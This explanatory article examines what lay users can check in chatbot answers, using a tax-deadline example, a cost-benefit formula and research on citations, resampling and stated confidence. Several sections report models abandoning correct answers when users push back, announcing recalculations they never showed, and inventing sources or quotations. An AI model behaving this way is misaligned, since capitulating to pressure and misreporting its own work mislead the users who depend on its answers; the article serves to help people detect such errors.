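# What lay users can verify about AI outputs, and what it costs them

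## What checking involves and when it is worth doing

Checking an AI output means finding out whether it is right by doing more than reading it and judging it plausible. This can be as simple as opening a link, or as involved as redoing a calculation by hand or paying an accountant to review it. Chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language) usually carry a notice that they make mistakes and that users should check anything important. This is fairly easy for an expert, such as a tax accountant, who can often spot a wrong filing rule just by reading it. A lay user, meaning someone who lacks the training to judge the output from their own knowledge, has to look elsewhere.

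Whether it is reasonable to expect lay users to check AI answers depends on how often the answers are wrong, how good the available checks are, how much time, effort or money they take, and how much harm a mistake would do. Each of these can be estimated at least roughly, and a short formula combines them.

### One answer, seven claims

Someone in the United States might ask a chatbot when their 2026 income tax return is due and what to do if it won't be ready. The chatbot might reply that the return is due on April 15, 2027, that anyone who needs longer can send in Form 4868 by that date and then has until October 15 to file and pay, and that the extension is automatic and free.

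This single piece of advice contains at least seven claims, a claim being one statement that can be true or false by itself. They cover the due date, the form number, the deadline for sending the form, the new filing date, the new payment date, whether the tax agency grants the extension without asking for a reason, and whether it charges a fee. Six of these are right. The error is in the words "and pay", and nothing in the wording reveals it. The extension doesn't cover payment, so any tax owed is still due in April. Somebody who owes $2,000 and pays it in October will face about $60 in late-payment penalties, plus interest.

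Anyone who reports how often AI systems are wrong therefore has to say what they are counting. The error rate is the share of outputs, or of claims, that are wrong before anyone checks. In this example, it is one out of one if we count outputs and one out of seven if we count claims.

A check's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it exposes. A false alarm is a correct output that a check leads the user to reject. For example, a user might reject the correct federal tax deadline after reading a page about a state tax with a different deadline.

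Researchers who study people's behavior use "overreliance" for accepting a wrong AI output and "underreliance" for rejecting a right one. These terms also describe the mistakes people make when they check outputs. Someone who accepts 26 of every 100 wrong answers has an overreliance of 26% and a catch rate of 74%. Rejection can take milder forms with longer pieces of writing, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also counts needless doubts and corrections as underreliance. Both terms describe what people do with an output, regardless of how they feel about it. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still act on its answer because they don't have time to do anything else.

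### True, supported, authentic

"Is it right?" combines three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether a picture or recording is authentic. Each needs different evidence, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

Suppose the chatbot attaches a link to its April 15 date. The claim is supported if the linked page states or plainly implies it. A true date would still be unsupported if the link went only to the tax agency's front page. A supported claim can also be false. In 2020 the US government moved the deadline to July 15 because of the pandemic. An article from that spring would support a July date, and a reader who didn't check when it was published could apply that date to the wrong year. Reading the cited page therefore shows whether a claim is supported, but it establishes the truth only as far as the page is reliable and current.

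With images, video and audio, the user wants to know whether the file is what it purports to be. The relevant evidence is who made the file, when, and with what. Establishing that a photograph is genuine does not verify its caption, because a real photograph of a flooded street may show another city ten years ago. An accurate report of a real flood can also be illustrated with a computer-generated picture.

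Each catch rate reported in the research applies to only one of these questions. Opening every link in an answer, for example, may be an excellent way to find unsupported claims but a poor way to find false ones.

### What a check costs

People usually think of checking as taking time, which is easier to measure than the attention it also takes. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) built a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. They assume that each further bit of checking takes more effort than the last. Early checks catch glaring errors, but later ones involve recomputing results, finding outside sources or consulting an expert. The assumption seems right for lay users too, who probably run out of easy checks sooner than professionals do. As *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out,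 most research on the burden of checking has looked at high-stakes settings such as clinics and legal advice, and much less has looked at how small routine checks add up over months of ordinary use.

Checking a source can also cost money. An accurate citation to a journal article is no use to a reader who can't get past the paywall. They can pay, look for a free copy, or settle for the abstract, which may not contain the sentence they need. Some checks disclose private information. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that case details sent to a commercial AI model may fall outside attorney-client privilege. Someone who pastes a medical letter into a second chatbot to check the first makes a smaller disclosure of the same kind.

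Checking can also make users reject correct answers, and this is the drawback people most easily forget. A confusing or outdated page can lead a user to reject a correct claim, and they then either act on something worse or spend time on a question they had already answered. A user who rejects every answer catches every error but gains nothing from asking.

The person checking bears the whole burden of the check, while the loss from an unchecked error often falls on somebody else. *AI Debt* treats unvalidated AI work as a kind of debt, often carried by someone other than the person who ran it up. An employee who forwards an unchecked summary saves time that a colleague then has to spend. A check can therefore be worth doing for everyone affected as a group even when it isn't for the user.

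### A rule for deciding

Let p be the error rate, d the check's catch rate, and f its false alarm rate. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of the check, and B the value lost by rejecting a right answer.

A user who accepts the answer unchecked can expect to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c every time. That user still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which has probability p × (1 − d), and loses B when the answer is right and the check raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p) × f. Comparing the two, checking comes out ahead when

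p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the harm that the check can be expected to prevent, and the right side is its full price.

Realistic values for checking time and catch rate come from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which members of the public judged AI answers against the full text of an article. They took about 46 seconds per answer, and their catch rate works out at about 74%. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, 46 seconds costs about 25 cents. If we ignore false alarms for now (f = 0) and assume that 9% of answers are wrong, the check starts to pay when the loss from a wrong answer exceeds about $3.80, which is 25 cents divided by 0.09 × 0.74. If only 1% of answers are wrong, that threshold rises to about $34.

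In the tax example, the claim about payment meets both criteria, since believing it costs the user $60 or more. The claim that the extension is free probably meets neither, because the user would find out about any fee when filling in the form.

These thresholds are low partly because a check took only 46 seconds. The participants already had the right document, and a user who must first find a reliable page might easily need five minutes. False alarms also raise the thresholds. The same experiment implies a false alarm rate of about 9%, and if the user spends 15 minutes finding another answer after each false alarm, B is $5. The table gives the smallest loss that justifies a check under each assumption.

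| Error rate | 46 seconds, no false alarms | 46 seconds, 9% false alarms at $5 each | Five minutes, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.60 | $7.50 |
| 9% | $3.80 | $10 | $25 |
| 1% | $34 | $95 | $225 |

False alarms matter more as AI systems improve, because when nearly every answer is right, most of the answers a fallible checker rejects will be right too. At a 1% error rate, this checker would reject about twelve right answers for every wrong one caught. This ratio is only a rough estimate, because 30% of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people who seldom see an error may reject fewer answers and miss more errors.

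An answer with ten claims needs ten checks, which at 46 seconds each take seven minutes and 40 seconds, or about $2.55. Whether they are worth doing depends on whether the error rate applies to each claim or to the whole answer, and confusing the two puts the result off by a factor of ten. If each claim independently has a 9% chance of being wrong, 61% of such answers contain at least one mistake, and the $3.80 threshold applies to each claim separately. If instead 9% of whole answers contain a mistake, the ten checks together guard against the same single mistake that one check guarded against before, and the loss has to exceed about $38 to justify them.

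If 9% of claims are wrong, about one answer in five still contains an error after the user has checked all ten of its claims. Checking can also remove correct claims. When all ten are right, a 9% false alarm rate gives a 61% chance that the user wrongly strikes out at least one.

So it makes little sense to check every claim with equal care. L varies greatly between claims in the same answer, and c falls when a single page settles several of them. In the tax example, an official page on extensions would settle both the filing date and the payment date, and the other five claims mostly don't need checking.

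Many people seem to reason roughly this way without doing the algebra. Columbia Journalism Review reports on interviews with twenty people who get news through AI. According to the Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar, they know the answers aren't perfect but find the convenience worth it "for most of what they're doing". They are right if being slightly wrong about a news story does them almost no harm.

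The rule only compares checking with not checking, so a check can be worth doing and still leave too much risk. If a tax mistake would cost $5,000, a 46-second check is clearly worthwhile. But with p at 9% and d at 74%, 2.3% of answers are wrong and still pass the check, for an expected loss of $117. Even after the check, it is worth hiring an accountant who charges less than that and gets it right.

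Users also don't know p, which varies by system and subject and can also depend on how recently things changed within a subject. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI systems on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles and old cases, but badly where a 2018 amendment had altered a statute. The rate of confidently stated errors reached 31.7%. Tax rules change every year, so it is reasonable to assume a higher p for the tax question than for a question about the boiling point of water.

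A user could try to learn p by recording the results of checks, but this takes many checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the standard statistical result that after k checks with no errors found, one can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 checks in a row with no errors. At 46 seconds each, this is almost four hours of work on one kind of question with one system, and it assumes that the checks miss nothing. Still, a user learns a little about p from each check that finds no error, and the rule does not count that benefit. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should inspect an AI system's work on multi-step tasks, concludes that as error rates fall, the value of checking shifts from catching errors towards keeping the user's trust at the right level.

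### Do people weigh checks this way?

The idea that people over-rely on AI because of how they weigh costs against benefits goes back to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), who took the framework from behavioral economics in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that people accept wrong AI predictions just as often when the predictions come with explanations. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected the reason was that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task.

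Five studies with 731 people on a crowdwork site tested this with mazes. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was correct. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored on their own in pilot tests. In some conditions, participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

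When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Adding a drawn route reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no difference in easy ones, which hardly anyone needed help with. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find one. Overreliance was higher in both medium and hard mazes when directions in words ("left, left, up, right") replaced the drawn route. Nobody accepted a wrong exit in a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

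The same people also overrelied less when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the final study, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn route when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn route than for written directions. In the notation above, hard mazes and written directions raise c, and the bonus raises the value of being right, so these results are consistent with the rule.

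This is good evidence that overreliance isn't simply a fixed quirk of the mind, but it is weaker evidence about tax questions. Anybody can see that a route that crosses a wall is wrong, whereas the false claim about payment looks exactly like the true ones around it. The researchers also deliberately made their explanations perfect, and real explanations aren't. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers had few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

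Later experiments suggest that stakes help less when errors are hard to see. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people on small visual details in films. They chose questions on which the AI advice was nearly always wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Where people had to ask for the advice, these stakes cut requests from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another. Accuracy rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%, respectively. People without AI got between 27% and 33% right.

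The money had a small effect in the predicted direction. The effect may have been small because participants misjudged p. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access to AI advice reported about twice the confidence of people without it, and someone who is sure an answer is right has little reason to doubt it, however much money is at stake. Ten cents may also have been too little to make much difference.

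Lijo's paper adds the question of how long a check should go on, which the simple rule leaves out by treating d as fixed. Suppose that a mistake, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, and that the chance of not having found it yet shrinks exponentially, so that after t minutes d equals 1 − e^(−t/κ). The next minute then has a chance of about p × e^(−t/κ) / κ of turning the mistake up. Finding it saves L − R, where R is the cost of the repair and everything is in minutes. It pays to go on until that chance times that saving has dropped to the one minute it costs, which happens at

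t = κ × ln(p × (L − R) / κ)

Checking is not worth any time if the error rate p is below κ / (L − R), where κ is the time it takes to find a mistake, R is the time it takes to repair it, and L is the time lost if it gets through. In Lijo's example, these are 5 minutes, 10 minutes and 10 hours, so the threshold is 0.85%. The user should check for about twelve minutes if the error rate is 9%, and for less than one minute if it is 1%.

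In both cases, the user stops checking when 0.85% of the finished answers still contain a mistake. So as long as p stays above the threshold, a better AI system saves a careful user time but doesn't reduce the mistakes in the finished work. Quicker checks do reduce them, because they lower the threshold.

In this model, a user who believes the error rate p is a tenth of its true value will appear about 12 minutes faster on each task but be 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra mistakes are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate in its instructions, it let none through.

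In Huang and colleagues' model, a very small difference in a worker's skill at catching errors can change the best policy from checking the AI's work to passing it on unchecked, even if the worker is neither biased nor lazy. Lay users are less able to find mistakes, which makes d smaller and gives them less reason to check.

### When checking eats the saving

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that any efficiency gain from using AI in legal practice brings a correspondingly greater need to check its outputs by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and don't show how they reach their results, and that lawyers' duties of honesty, including the duty not to mislead the court, do not allow them to accept any rate of error.

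Yuvaraj's newspaper summary of the paper, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents the argument as a hypothesis. It also cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms produced false or inaccurate information between 17% and 33% of the time. When p is that high and L includes a lost case or a judge's reprimand, a lawyer who applies the rule will check practically everything. The remaining question is how much using AI still saves after that checking.

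LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a sympathetic account in an online law journal, gives the example of an AI system that does research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours and returns it with 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the AI's claim about it, which the article says could well take eight hours or more. That is about 19 minutes per citation. At 24 minutes, checking would take the full ten hours. How much time the lawyer saves therefore depends almost entirely on the minutes spent per citation, and neither LLRX nor Yuvaraj's summary gives a measurement of that.

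Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in a Canadian legal magazine, disputes this. It objects that no practitioner studies or timings support the paper. It adds that lawyers have always had to verify things, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one. The point about junior colleagues is a good one, since checking AI research should be compared with checking human research, not with doing no checking. But a lawyer rightly replies in the comments that citations in textbooks refer to cases that exist. The search for an invented case has no natural end, and a lawyer can lose a good deal of time before concluding that there is nothing to find.

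Some timings of professional work in general partly support Yuvaraj. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its collection of realistic professional assignments, roughly 100 times faster than human experts. Lijo points out that in OpenAI's own paper, experts worked between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster with GPT-5, the company's leading model in 2025, once they had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Review and rework therefore removed nearly all of the advertised gain, leaving a saving of about 11% to 28% of the expert's time. Newer models fail less often, so less work has to be redone, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would have capped the gain at 3.6 times even if every output had been right.

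The paradox doesn't hold as a general law because the effort needed to check an output doesn't depend on how much effort the AI saved. Some outputs that take hours to produce can be checked in seconds. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses this asymmetry to predict which tasks AI will master. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, describes economic research according to which AI adoption has so far clustered where people can check outputs quickly. With a legal database, a user can quickly confirm that a case exists, but confirming that it supports the argument usually means reading it.

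The argument is also much weaker when little is at stake, because p × d × L is then small. The user can skip the check or just glance at the output and still keep the saving. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction, reporting that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. Yuvaraj also grants that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

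Even in core legal work, a lawyer has options between checking everything and not using AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what a lawyer may do when verification takes a lot of effort: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only on the parts that are easy to verify, verify everything anyway, or verify what can be verified and take responsibility for the rest. A lawyer's duties don't allow relying on the output without any verification.

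A layperson with a legal problem has no such duty and fewer of these choices. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who took legal problems to AI systems, and found that most of the accounts don't mention any verification. A mistake can cause these people as large a loss as it would a law firm's client. Their checks take longer and catch less, because they don't know which database to open or how to read what they find. A lawyer who rejects a correct AI answer can still do the research by hand, but many laypeople have no affordable alternative, so B is also large for them.

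## Asking the AI for its sources or asking it again

The quickest checks use only the chatbot. The user can ask where a claim comes from, ask whether the chatbot is sure, or ask the original question again in a new chat. Each check takes between ten seconds and a minute. But the same system produces both replies, so an error in the first can easily reappear in the second.

### Where does this come from?

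A chatbot without web search can't look up a source. Its language model learned from a huge body of text by predicting what comes next, and it writes answers the same way. It keeps no record of which document a fact came from, and often the fact didn't come from any single document. When a user asks for a source, the model generates a likely author, title and journal. For a famous paper, these are usually correct because the real reference appeared many times in the training text. For an obscure point, the model may cite something that doesn't exist.

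The actual sources behind an answer can also be weak. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), a press release about research on health answers, notes that chatbots draw on question-and-answer forums and social media. The scientific material they use is typically limited to publicly available articles, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies.

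A chatbot with web search runs queries, reads some of the pages it finds and uses their text as input when it writes its answer. A claim in the answer may therefore come from the cited page, but the system can also write a claim from learned patterns and attach a page on the same topic. If the user asks for a source only after reading the answer, the claim already exists and the system searches for a page to fit it. That page can still be a good source, but the link isn't evidence for the claim until someone opens it.

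When the British consumer organization Which? tested chatbots, it repeatedly found sources that were vague, nonexistent or dubious, such as old forum threads. Users can quickly spot a nonexistent source, because the link fails or a search for the title finds nothing. But a user who rejects the claim for that reason alone may be rejecting a true one.

### Which sentence says so?

Asking for the exact sentence the claim relies on takes no longer than asking for a source, and it is easier to check. The user can open the page, paste six or seven of the words into the browser's search box and see within seconds whether they are there. A chatbot that has just read the page can copy the sentence, but one without the page has to reconstruct it and may produce a fluent quotation that nobody wrote. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot may have invented or paraphrased the sentence, or the page may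 have changed.

Asking for the supporting sentence also ties the source to one claim. In the tax example, the chatbot can't quote a sentence supporting "and pay" from the tax agency's page on extensions, because the page gives extra time only for filing. A link to the page alone would seem to support the whole answer.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) calls such a trace from a claim to its evidence a receipt, and argues that people who have to sign off on AI work should ask for receipts rather than confidence. The paper describes a case in which an AI model combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. This is only one case, but it shows how a good source for the numbers can make an unrelated sentence seem credible. A user who finds the quoted sentence on the page still has to read the passage to judge whether it supports the claim.

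### "Are you sure?"

When a user asks this question, the software feeds the whole conversation, now ending with an expression of doubt, back into the model, which writes a likely reply rather than consulting a store of facts. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) explain in *Certainty robustness* why that reply is often a retraction. Companies train chatbots on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer a polite apology to stubbornness, so the training can teach a model to treat doubt as a sign of error. Researchers call the general tendency to side with the user "sycophancy".

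Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, without web search or other tools. They then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, with "You are wrong!"

| Model | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost |
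|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 | 2 of 169 | 11 of 31 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 | 9 of 131 | 11 of 69 | 93 of 131 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 | 72 of 133 | 11 of 67 | 30 of 133 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 | 6 of 73 | 18 of 127 | 14 of 73 |

When asked whether it was sure, each model corrected less than a quarter of its wrong answers. GPT-5.2 also abandoned more than half of its right answers, so a user who always took its second answer would have ended up with 67 right answers instead of 133.

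Whether it is worth asking "Are you sure?" depends heavily on the model. Suppose asking takes ten seconds (about 6 cents of the user's time), 9% of answers are wrong, and each false alarm costs $5 of the user's time. Under the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile, asking makes sense with Gemini 3 Pro once a wrong answer would cost about $5, but with GPT-5.2 only once it would cost about $310. These numbers are rough because the test questions were hard and the rates may differ on ordinary ones.

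All four models are now at least a generation old, and the experiment didn't control for answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked again without expressing doubt. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) controlled for this by replaying conversations with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, once with a line of pushback and once without it, and counting only the difference.

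In a test on 240 short moral dilemmas, models differed in whether mild doubt or a stated opposite opinion from the user affected them more. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user didn't push back, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the opposite opinion. Both had little effect on Claude Opus 5. Both kinds of pushback had much larger effects on questions where a model's answers already varied between attempts. So a lay user can't assume that a rule of thumb about asking "Are you sure?" will work the same way with another chatbot, or probably with another version of the same one.

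Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have correct answers, unlike moral dilemmas, so they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or just giving in to the user. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without any pushback, and the great majority of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing new calculations. When the user stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one exchange, it announced a recalculation but showed none and gave a new wrong number.

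This suggests that a layperson can look for new working or a newly opened page in the reply, which at least gives them something to inspect, unlike a bare apology followed by a different answer. But working can also mislead. When the researchers planted a derivation with one mistake in it, Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to stick to the wrong answer after the user disputed it.

*Who Flips?* (2026), which challenged correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, found that models were more likely to give way on professional law and moral disputes than on mathematics. This is a risk for people with legal problems, because they are less able than a mathematics student to see that the second answer is worse.

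### "How sure are you, in percent?"

Accurate stated confidence would be very useful because it would give the user an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Some models do this fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Each answer's score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A right answer given at 80% scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64. Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25%, averages 0.1875.

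Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.10, as did a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, though some of them were reasonably accurate. Within each generation, the larger models did better, which matters to people on free plans because they often get a smaller model.

In other tests, stated confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. On the hardest document questions, where models had to link five look-ups in a folder full of irrelevant files, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez reports that the models were as confident when wrong as when right.

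Saadat and Nemzer also asked models to state their confidence in each answer, adding that number to the score if the answer was right and subtracting it if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, and they describe it as well calibrated. But a model that got the same 169 questions right and stated a confidence of 100 every time would have scored 13,800. The score mostly rewards accuracy, and it can't show whether a user could have spotted the 31 wrong answers from the stated confidence.

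### The same question in a fresh chat

A chatbot can give a different answer when asked the same question again, because its software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, based on probabilities the model computes. The answers agree when the model's training strongly favors one answer, but vary when the model is close to guessing.

The chat has to be new because otherwise the earlier answer becomes part of the input. Huang and Zhang found that when a conversation about the moral dilemmas already contained a verdict the model didn't usually give, the model switched away from it only about half as often as independent answers would have. That fell to about 40% when the verdict came with a written rationale. Some chatbots also carry memories between conversations, so it is safest to turn that feature off before asking again.

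When a question is asked repeatedly, agreement between the answers generally predicts accuracy better than the model's stated confidence does. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models each question 50 times, using three sets of difficult questions. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the agreement rate was closer to the model's actual accuracy than its stated confidence was. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-5.4's stated confidence was off by 52 percentage points on average, and its agreement rate by 18. But on the same set, Claude Opus 4.6's answers agreed 84% of the time and were right 48% of the time.

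Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of chats and the right one in the other 40%. If a user asks in three separate chats, all three answers are wrong about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and all three are right about 6% of the time, so when all three agree, they are wrong in about three cases out of four. In the remaining 72% of cases the answers disagree, and the user knows that at least one is wrong but not which. Going with the majority gives the wrong answer 65% of the time, slightly more often than asking once.

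If the model gives the same wrong answer in 95% of chats, a user who asks in three separate chats will get that answer all three times 86% of the time. If the model gives it in every chat, asking again will never reveal the error. The claim about paying in October could well be this kind of error, since many loosely written web pages say that an extension gives people "until October 15".

Such errors may also persist as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers per question from open models of various sizes and separated the errors that stayed the same from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many constant ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a standard agreement test picked out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but 36% to 54% of the time when they were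 constant, which is about chance or worse. A different AI model seldom repeated a constant error, which is a reason to ask another system.

On easy questions, most of the remaining errors do seem to be the kind that varies between attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test of elementary tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked each question repeatedly and in closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across the repeats and versions, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success was enough, all five reached 100%. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already failed, and almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved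 reading images, so models should do better on ordinary text questions.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) uses questions closer to those people actually ask. Staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then hand-scored the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

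Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. They also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Models repeatedly presented outdated policies and figures as current, and gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A model that has learned last year's figure, or the English rule, can repeat it when asked again the next day. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish an overall error rate.

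### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can catch some errors that repeating it misses, provided the new wording adds detail. Asking "What are the rules in Scotland as of this month?" may steer the model away from its default answer, and with web search it changes what the system looks for. In a test of money questions, Which? found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024. The answers also depended on whether the question made clear that the user was in the UK. An American with a state tax question should presumably name the state and the tax year.

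It can also help to reverse the question. Someone who has read that payment can wait until October could ask in one chat "Can I pay in October without a penalty?" and in another "Do I have to pay by April to avoid a penalty?" A consistent chatbot will answer yes to exactly one. Huang and Zhang used such pairs and found only a small lean towards "yes" or "no" in neutral conversations, at most about 7 points on the moral dilemmas. After pushback, the answers often shifted towards "no", by up to 26 points, for both versions of the question. A user who is already arguing with the chatbot should therefore start a new chat before trying this.

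Adding more to the question doesn't always help. When the Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services, giving them example answers made them less accurate. The models' answers also varied widely in quality.

### When the seconds are well spent

An AI that confirms its answer is mostly repeating it, so the confirmation usually adds no information. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to their own answers being true. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they barely moved when the researchers asked again or agreed with the answer. They shifted mainly when the researchers contradicted the answer with a different one.

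A user seems to get more from giving the chatbot the official page than from asking whether it is certain. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models did poorly at working out the ratings unaided, and better when the researchers supplied relevant evidence. Matching one of PolitiFact's six ratings is harder than telling true from false, so the result probably understates how well the models can tell true claims from false ones.

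For most questions, the best follow-up is therefore to ask for the page and exact sentence behind the one claim where a mistake would be harmful. If the reply includes a working link, the user can read the sentence on the page itself. If the AI offers only reassurance, the claim is about as uncertain as before, and anyone who owes $2,000 in tax should look up the deadline themselves.

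## Checking whether a citation supports the claim

When a chatbot gives a link, the user can check its claim against a page the chatbot didn't write. The user has to find out whether the source exists, whether it is about the subject, whether it states the claim, and whether it is trustworthy. Each step usually takes longer than the one before. Opening the link and glancing at the page takes perhaps 15 seconds. Finding and reading the right passage takes closer to a minute, since people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues needed 46 seconds with the article already in front of them. Judging the publisher takes a few seconds if it is the tax agency, and several minutes if it is an unfamiliar website.

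A user can stop checking as soon as a source fails one of these steps. But the sources chatbots cite rarely fail the two quick steps, so users can catch most unsupported claims only by reading the passage.

### Does the source exist?

If the link opens, the source exists. If the link fails, the page may have moved or closed, or the chatbot may have made up the address. The user can often find out which by pasting the address into the Wayback Machine, a free archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page was real and the user can read the copy instead.

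Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They took the links that ten older models and research agents had given in answer to 100 questions, and counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the archive had no copy from any date. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, and between 5% and 18% were dead, whether or not the archive had a copy. The highest rates came from a research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 113 links per question. In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, 8% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On health care and medicine questions, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead.

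A dead link doesn't prove that the AI invented the source. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to real pages that had since gone offline. The archive also misses many pages, so the lack of a copy strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that a page never existed. Automated link checkers also raise false alarms because many academic publishers block them. When Rao and colleagues retried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were there.

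Developers can fix most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test links before answering, each model's share of dead links fell below 1%. As more chatbots test their links, a working link will become weaker evidence that anything else about the citation is right.

### Invented court cases

Court cases are harder to look up, because a legal citation is often two names and a string of volume and page numbers. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

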